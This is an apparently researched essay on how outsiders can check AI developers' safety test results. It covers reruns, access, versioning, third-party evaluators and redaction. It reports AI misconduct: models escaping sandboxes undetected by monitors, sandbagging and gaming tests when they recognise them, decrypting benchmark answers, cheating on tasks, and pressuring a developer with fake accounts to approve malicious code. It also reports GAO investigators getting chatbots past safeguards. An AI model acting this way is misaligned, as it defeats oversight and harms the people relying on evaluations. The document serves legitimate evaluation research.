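Suppose the developer in the invented case supplies everything in the table. An outsider runs the 200 questions once, and the model gets 104 right, or 52%. The developer had reported 88 right, or 44%, and concluded that the model was "below our danger threshold" of 50%.

Whether the 8-point gap could be luck depends on how consistently the model answers. Suppose that, with the developer's settings, it always gets 58 questions right, gets each of another 60 right half the time, and always gets the other 82 wrong. Its average score would be 58 + 30 = 88, the same as the developer's.

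- Only the 60 inconsistent questions vary between runs. Each adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the number of right answers, so the total variance is 15.
- The difference between two runs has twice that variance, 30. Its standard error is √30, which is about 5.5 questions or 2.7 percentage points.
- The actual difference is 16 questions, or 2.9 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap this large in only about one pair of runs in 300.

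The outsider has to run the test several times to find out how consistent the model is. At the extreme, if the model had a 44% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error would be 5 points and a gap of 8 would be unremarkable. Extra runs also make the outsider's average more precise, but averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error of the difference only from 2.7 to 2.0 points, because the developer's figure would still come from a single run.

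The earlier confidence interval of 37% to 51% for the developer's score does not apply to this comparison. It describes how much the score might change with a different 200 questions of the same kind. Here both sides used the same questions, so an unusually easy set would be equally easy for both. A developer that wrongly included this uncertainty would get a standard error of about 5 points and could dismiss the gap as chance.

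Question sampling does matter for a claim about the model's general ability. The outsider's score of 52% has an interval of about 45% to 59%, which includes the 50% threshold. So the outsider has good evidence that something differed between the two runs, but not that the model would score above 50% on laboratory troubleshooting in general.

If the developer has published per-task results, the outsider can look for the cause by comparing the two runs question by question. Two runs in the same set-up should disagree on about 30 questions, with each run right on about 15 of them. If the outsider's extra right answers are mostly on questions the model had never got right before, the set-ups probably differ. The outsider can then change one element at a time, for instance by having the same scientists mark both sets of answers.

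The reason for the outsider's higher score matters less to the safety verdict than the score itself. If the outsider wrote a better prompt, the developer's 44% would still be accurate, but the model would have scored above the danger threshold. A score of 36% from the outsider would be only weak evidence in the developer's favour, because weaker prompting or blocked questions could explain it.

Outsiders can mislead readers too, for example by running the test many times and publishing only the best result. That wouldn't explain a score of 52% here, because with the consistency assumed, the highest of 20 runs would average only about 47.6%. A more serious worry is that the outsider tested a later version of the model that had learned the questions in training.

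### Getting hold of the same model

Outsiders often can't get the version of a model that the developer tested. Anthropic kept its split between Mythos and Fable in the latest versions, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations working in biology or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2, and everyone else gets Fable 5.2. Most outsiders therefore can't repeat tests in biology and cybersecurity, the areas where they might most want to.

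Suppose safeguards of this kind block 30 of the 200 invented questions, and the model gets 78 of the other 170 right. Without the safeguards, its score could be anywhere from 39% to 54%, so the rerun would neither confirm nor contradict the verdict.

Government testers may get access to model versions that the public never will. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports results from pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In one experiment, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of attempts. The rate for earlier models was below 15%.

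An outsider would struggle to reproduce the 45% figure even with the right tasks, because it excludes runs in which the model refused to try. The model refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there, so an outsider who counted refusals as failures would publish a figure about a third as large for the same behaviour. AISI also tested a newer model, code-named DERWENT, which escaped in 32% of its attempts. AISI hasn't disclosed whose model it is, so outsiders don't know which developer to ask.

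A company may change a model it sells without changing the model's name. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the versioning problem. They note that on one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of the test. The researchers know of no company that lets users choose an exact version, promises to keep old versions available, and gives users good reason to trust that it will do both.

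Even in a fixed version of a commercial chatbot, the developer may add hidden instructions, content filters, web search or a memory of past conversations to the language model, and can change any of these without telling users. Michaelov and colleagues point out that an outsider then can't tell whether a result comes from the model or from one of these additions. This matters a great deal for claims about what the model itself can do, but may not matter for claims about the whole product, provided the product stays the same.

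OpenAI's o3 is a well-known example of confusion over which system a score described. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and said it could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems written for the research institute Epoch AI. No other available model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI tested the public version after its release in April 2025 and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). On a test of roughly 300 problems, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 6 points, and this gap was about 15.

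OpenAI had said at the time that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the score was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI said that it had tuned the public version for speed. Both scores may therefore have been accurate for different systems, but it was misleading to use the same name for both systems.

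FrontierMath is now nearly solved. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part, in September. That score is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but some developers show outsiders only a summary of it or none of it. Outsiders who rerun a test may therefore not get the full transcripts they need to find out why a model failed.

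Even outsiders with special access can't always see a model's full reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 acted as it did.

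Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, and GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. The technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

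### Questions, money and permission

Outsiders who can use the tested model may still lack the test questions. Epoch AI has published only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so outsiders can rerun less than 4% of the test and have to rely on Epoch AI for the rest. OpenAI, whose models Epoch AI tests, paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough.

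The cost of a rerun depends mostly on the kind of test. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. If each of the 200 questions took 2,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output, including the model's reasoning, one run would cost about $83. Grading would cost far more, because two scientists who each spent five minutes on every answer would need a total of 33 hours, or about $3,300 at $100 an hour. An AI grader would be much cheaper, but the rerun would then use a different grader from the original test.

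Repeating the human baseline is even harder, because an outsider would have to recruit ten scientists who had not seen the questions. Long tasks with many steps can also use far more tokens than short written answers.

Companies' terms of use may forbid the test. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. The companies didn't allow researchers to get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to study threats to national security, and they sometimes suspended people who reported flaws. Researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action.

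The brief proposes a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish researchers who test in good faith. Many software companies give similar protection to people who look for security flaws. Without this promise, a researcher who asks a chatbot 200 questions about dangerous laboratory work could look like a criminal to the company's automatic systems. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for a safe harbour in an open letter in March 2024. The brief predates all current leading models, and companies may have changed their terms since.

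### Public interfaces and downloadable weights

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to calculate its answers. An outsider who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Other developers offer access only through a chat website or an API, a connection that lets programs send questions to the model.

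| | Chat website | API | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the outsider fix the version? | No | Sometimes, until the developer withdraws it | Yes |
| Can the outsider control instructions and tools? | Very little | Partly | Yes |
| Can the outsider remove safeguards? | Only by outwitting them | Only by outwitting them | Often, by training the model further |
| Can the outsider study the model's inner workings? | No | No | Yes |
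| Can the developer stop the test? | Yes | Yes | Not technically |

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that studies measuring how a closed model performs can be reliable "only in principle", because the developer would first have to solve the versioning problem. Downloadable weights are enough for this purpose, but they don't guarantee identical results, since different hardware, software or numerical compression can change a model's answers. The researchers advise recording these details and keeping a copy of the weights in case the developer withdraws them.

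Outsiders who download a model's weights know which model they are testing, but they can't tell from the weights whether the developer tested the same one. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The company had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Its public weights gave everyone a fixed model to compare with the advertised ranking.

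Researchers benefit from being free to modify a model's weights, but criminals can just as easily use that freedom to remove its safeguards. Developers of the most capable models generally keep their weights private, so outsiders are least able to rerun tests this way on the models that might be most dangerous.

### The US government's covert tests

Outsiders need only a public interface to show that a system can do something, because a single success proves it. Michaelov and colleagues call this an existence proof.

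The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for Congress, produced four such results in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, describes how investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to give them information that could help someone plan an attack, which was a bombing in two cases and damage to the electrical grid in the other two. The investigators triggered the chatbots' safeguards every time but got past them with common techniques. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

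*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators first tried prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four chatbots. They succeeded after improvising in response to each chatbot's answers. A tester who had stopped at the prewritten prompts would have reported that the safeguards on all four worked.

Brinsa also reports that OpenAI responded that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and judged that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO judged whether the whole conversation gave an attacker a workable plan. Both can be right, because a user can assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable. A developer that reports only the share of bad answers could therefore make its safeguards look very effective while users still got what they wanted.

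GAO's results show that these safeguards did not reliably stop a determined user with no special skills. They don't provide a failure rate, because GAO ran only one test on each chatbot and planned to stop as soon as it had potentially workable information. They also don't rank the companies, because GAO assigned the two scenarios at random and didn't publish which chatbot produced which plan.

The test is also hard for others to repeat because GAO withheld its techniques, for good reason, and the companies have changed their products since the spring. GAO says that the information wasn't new and that the chatbots helped by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved properly, someone would have to compare people working with and without the chatbots.

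### Repeatable results that are still wrong

A result is reproducible if a rerun gives the same answer, and valid if the test measures what people say it measures. If an outsider follows the developer's instructions exactly and gets the same 44% score, that is good evidence that the developer reported its score honestly. But if the developer's prompt was poor and a better one would have produced 60%, the outsider has repeated the developer's mistake. An exact rerun is therefore the best check on honesty, but a rerun with deliberately better elicitation is a better check on the safety verdict.

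Volkswagen's emissions cheating is an extreme case. The cars' software detected the official laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. Repeating the test gave the same clean result, and researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

AI models can also recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways in which a model might exploit this: by underperforming on tests of ability, known as sandbagging, or by acting more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would. If the invented model could answer 55% of the questions but deliberately failed a fifth of those, it would score 44%. If it did this in both the developer's run and the outsider's, the close agreement between them would make the wrong score look more trustworthy.

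A model can also score higher by recognising the test. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A rerun could produce the same high score even if the model didn't find the information in the intended way.

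Models now very often consider whether they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, 凤凰网 reports, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. The research came from Neo Research and covered Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone can download the weights of both models, so running a model on one's own computers doesn't stop it from suspecting a test.

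A model can suspect a test and still act normally, so the 96% isn't the share of runs in which Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour. Researchers have found that such suspicion has quite different effects on what models do.

In November 2026 an outsider tested Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment designed to tempt models into taking forbidden shortcuts. The model took them in 34% of runs. After the tester added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls these results very tentative because they came from a few days' work. On a more ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw.

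In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did *worse* in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved the results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

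These findings are compatible. The sentence added to Fable 5.2's instructions revealed not only that it was being tested but also part of the purpose, which was to test behaviour. If the effect depends on what the model guesses the purpose to be, recognising a test could make its results look either better or worse than its behaviour in real use. An outsider can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is more dangerous than its score suggests.

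Developers don't report enough for readers to correct the results for a model's awareness of being tested. In 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs inside the model that this awareness had shaped a particular choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives almost no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

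Even testers with privileged access can disagree about what a good result means. During one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Rerunning the test would probably produce the same good behaviour without settling the disagreement.

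More realistic tests can be harder for models to distinguish from real use. In the simulated AI company that Souly and colleagues built, the models did little better than chance at telling the two apart. But those were older models, and newer ones may recognize the same scenario as a test.

An outsider can also vary the clues that might let a model recognise a test and see whether the results change. This takes only ordinary access to the model, as the experiment on Fable 5.2 showed. With the weights, researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, as Anthropic does with its own models. But comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use requires records of real use, which belong to the developer if the model runs only on the developer's computers.

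## Can evaluators inside a company do the checking for everyone else?

A developer can show its private records to a third-party evaluator, who reports to the public. Readers can then rely on the evaluator's word rather than the developer's alone, but they still depend on how much the developer let the evaluator see and publish.

In the worked case, if a developer hides half of its flags, a model with a reassuring report has a 12% chance of being dangerous. Suppose an evaluator reads the raw results of every test and publicly contradicts the developer in four out of five cases where the developer has hidden a flag. If nobody contradicts a reassuring report, the chance that the model is dangerous is then 4.7%. If readers think there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is too close to the company to contradict it at all, the figure is about 9%. Reading the results won't catch dangerous models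 that the test missed. To catch those, the evaluator has to run better tests, which requires access to the model.

### How much access evaluators need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal calculations and train it further. Developers may also share the training data, their own test results and details of the safeguards. The time evaluators get before release ranges from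 none to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers combine model access and information into three levels, which they match to the grades of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
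- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest jumps in ability or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluator's results.

Even an evaluator with black-box access may see much more than the public does. In the invented example, the developer could supply the version with refusal training removed, and the evaluator could rerun the 200 questions properly. But a rerun would not reveal whether the model had failed some on purpose.

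*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that evaluators need to do more than question a model. An evaluator who can see inside a model can search for its weaknesses more efficiently, and one who can train it further may bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, add that deeper access protects developers, because evaluators with more time and context are less likely to overstate a danger.

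The best evidence for this argument comes from models that recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's reasoning. When they removed its thoughts about being tested, the rate at which it secretly broke rules rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send the model questions could not have run this experiment. Anthropic also looked inside Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, although it mentioned this in only 0.8%.

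Because the effect differs between models, evaluators need this kind of access to measure it in each one. Apollo Research proposes that if a developer used a method in its own tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in wider access, but the proposal seems reasonable because the developer has already built the tools.

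The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to testing only the finished model shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company's own staff are already using the model, and these risks can depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Evaluators can also miss the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, but AISI was unable to test the final version, so readers had only OpenAI's own testing of it to rely on.

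### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. An evaluator who can see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to.

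Attackers also target evaluators, and METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. A developer can also let evaluators use white-box tools through a controlled interface without handing over the model's weights. The researchers concede that setting this up takes staff time, and that some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow or awkward for large models. Their conclusion that companies can "likely" manage the risks rests mostly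 on analogies with other industries, not on trials with AI developers.

One way to reduce the danger is embedded evaluation, in which evaluators work in the developer's offices on the developer's computers, so they don't have to store its secrets on their own systems. This became much more common in the second half of 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for it in September.

### What evaluators saw in 2026 and what they could publish

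METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. Outsiders could not have investigated this, because they had neither the models nor the records.

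In August METR published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research says testing a finished model could not have caught it, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

The terms of such work vary a great deal, even for the same evaluator:

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator could see | What the developer could hold back | Who controlled the report |
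|---|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | Anything in the published summary | OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR at Anthropic (August to October) | Internal data, staff, and the private version of a risk report | Any non-public information | METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (announced in November) | "Selected" models, training records and monitoring systems | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm | Apollo Research |
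| Transluce at OpenAI (from December) | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and some internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Transluce |

METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of the June summary, but some bad news still appeared in it. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, so the model's score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. Readers can't know whether OpenAI's teams removed anything.

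Anthropic gave METR more freedom. In October it announced that METR staff would have "employee-like" access, with company equipment and workspace. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article on a French technology site, reports that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

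A review METR published in November shows what such access can reveal. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but outside readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

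METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

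Readers can examine part of the evidence. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

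In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings along the way. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to request redactions and delays.

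These first assessments cover alignment and safeguards. None of the four assessors is assigned to repeat OpenAI's biology tests, so they would be little help to a reader who doubts a verdict like the one in the invented case. Anthropic's evaluators do include SecureBio.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

The first public dispute over these agreements began within three weeks. Six people from Apollo Research were to spend four months inside OpenAI and assess four claims: that training had not encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests did not bring out such behaviour, that it had not occurred when the company used the models internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

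In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI considered "one part of one model's training" to be the full scope of the work. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements and quotes Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, which wrote that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

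If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo could say something about the first of the four claims but very little about the others. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to widen the access later. But in November OpenAI had promised models and training checkpoints for the *first* stage, so access to part of one model's training would be less than it announced. It had promised only "selected" models and data, though, without specifying which ones. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and the talks were still going on when the quarrel became public.

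Both sides had already accepted that the pilot was limited. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, but Transluce said its pilot didn't offer this either.

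Apollo had at least secured the right to describe the limits it worked under. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. Transluce will likewise publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Without such rights, an evaluator could truthfully report finding no problems, and readers would not learn that it had seen only a small part of the evidence.

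### Should readers have to trust an evaluator's judgement?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that evaluators should publish much more than their conclusions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. So she wants outside investigators to spend less time auditing claims and more time producing evidence, as scientists do.

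On this view, the evidence is difficult to interpret, and another competent person could reach a different conclusion from the evaluator's. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but thinks that, as far as possible, they should be able to read the report and form their own view on hard scientific questions without having to trust the evaluators' judgement.

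Suppose an evaluator reads the transcripts from the invented test and finds that the model refused 22 of the questions. Depending on how refusals count, the score could be as low as 44%, which is below the danger threshold, or as high as 55%, which is above it. Honest evaluators could therefore disagree about the verdict. Readers need to know about the refusals to decide which verdict to accept. If they see only the evaluator's verdict, they again have a conclusion they can't check, though it comes from a more trustworthy source.

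Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. AI companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, whereas legal and social obstacles make it hard to share that detail privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

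Cotra admits that METR has fallen short of this ideal. Its report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods, but METR did not share its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. That may be true of the evidence METR printed, but without the prompts and code, readers can't repeat the analysis or judge what it may have missed.

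METR's assessment of Anthropic six weeks later was much further from the ideal. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Cotra doesn't want readers to rely on an evaluator's judgement in such cases.

A good reason to keep some findings confidential is that employees may speak more freely if they don't expect to read their words in a public report. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects staff, but it also gives the company a say over inconvenient testimony. Apollo can still disclose a refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

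Evaluators can also get confidential findings to the people who need them sooner. Goodfire can tell OpenAI's researchers about a fault in a training run while they still have time to fix it, without first negotiating what the public may read. Private reports can go to people with power over the company, too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete, unredacted findings.

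The strongest argument for protecting trade secrets concerns safety as well as money. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing how one company sped up its research could increase the danger by helping its rivals do the same. Cotra counts it as a benefit that companies learn from one another's reports, but they could learn methods for speeding up research as well as safety work. This argument justifies redacting only details that a rival could use, not, for example, the number of refusals in a laboratory test. An evaluator who redacts a method can still describe the kind of evidence involved and how much the conclusion depends on it.

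### Independence

An evaluator who has seen everything is still little use to readers if it can't risk annoying the company. METR says on its risk assessments page that it takes no payment for them, but it accepts free access and free use of models. Access may matter more than money. METR lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. So METR has relied on the company's cooperation for every closed model on its list.

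So far Anthropic has not punished METR for criticism. METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. Three months later METR's staff were working inside the company. This is encouraging, but it was Anthropic's choice, and other companies don't have to react the same way.

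Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned this down, which counts in its favour, but it is still hard to criticise a possible buyer.

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. METR's Frontier Risk Report was an early user, and Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for five things. Transluce has described its terms in enough detail to compare:

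| What the letter asks for | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no pay that depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Several organisations with different expertise, free to disclose disagreements | OpenAI chose four organisations with different tasks |
| Open methods, findings and terms, narrow and time-limited redactions, and direct contact with the board | Transluce published its terms and can go to a board committee, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information in general |
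| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce lists none among its terms |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Transluce says that its access is not comparable to this |

The signatories include staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, who would benefit from better terms, but also many academics with less at stake. Asking for several evaluators is especially sensible, because if two evaluators each independently miss half of the flags that a developer hides, together they miss only a quarter. This works only if they examine the same evidence, but OpenAI has given its four assessors largely separate tasks.

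### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. The record of earlier outside evaluations is not encouraging. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

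Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so by this count they ignored at most 86%, and the true share may be much lower. The reports also predate the autumn's embedded arrangements, in which evaluators can talk directly to the engineers responsible. The researchers traced some influence on government policy for only 40 of 211 worrying findings, and just one of those cases involved binding action.

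## How can results be checked when the details are secret or dangerous to publish?

Some test details would do harm if everyone could read them. A good answer to a question about making a virus more dangerous could help someone do it, and a description of an unpatched software flaw could help attackers find it. Researchers call such details information hazards. Developers keep other details secret to protect their value. A rival could use stolen model weights without paying to train a model, and test questions become useless once models have learned the answers. Because a developer could also use any of these reasons to hide a bad result, outsiders need ways to check a claim without seeing everything behind it.

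### Who should see what

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information from biology tests into three tiers in its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

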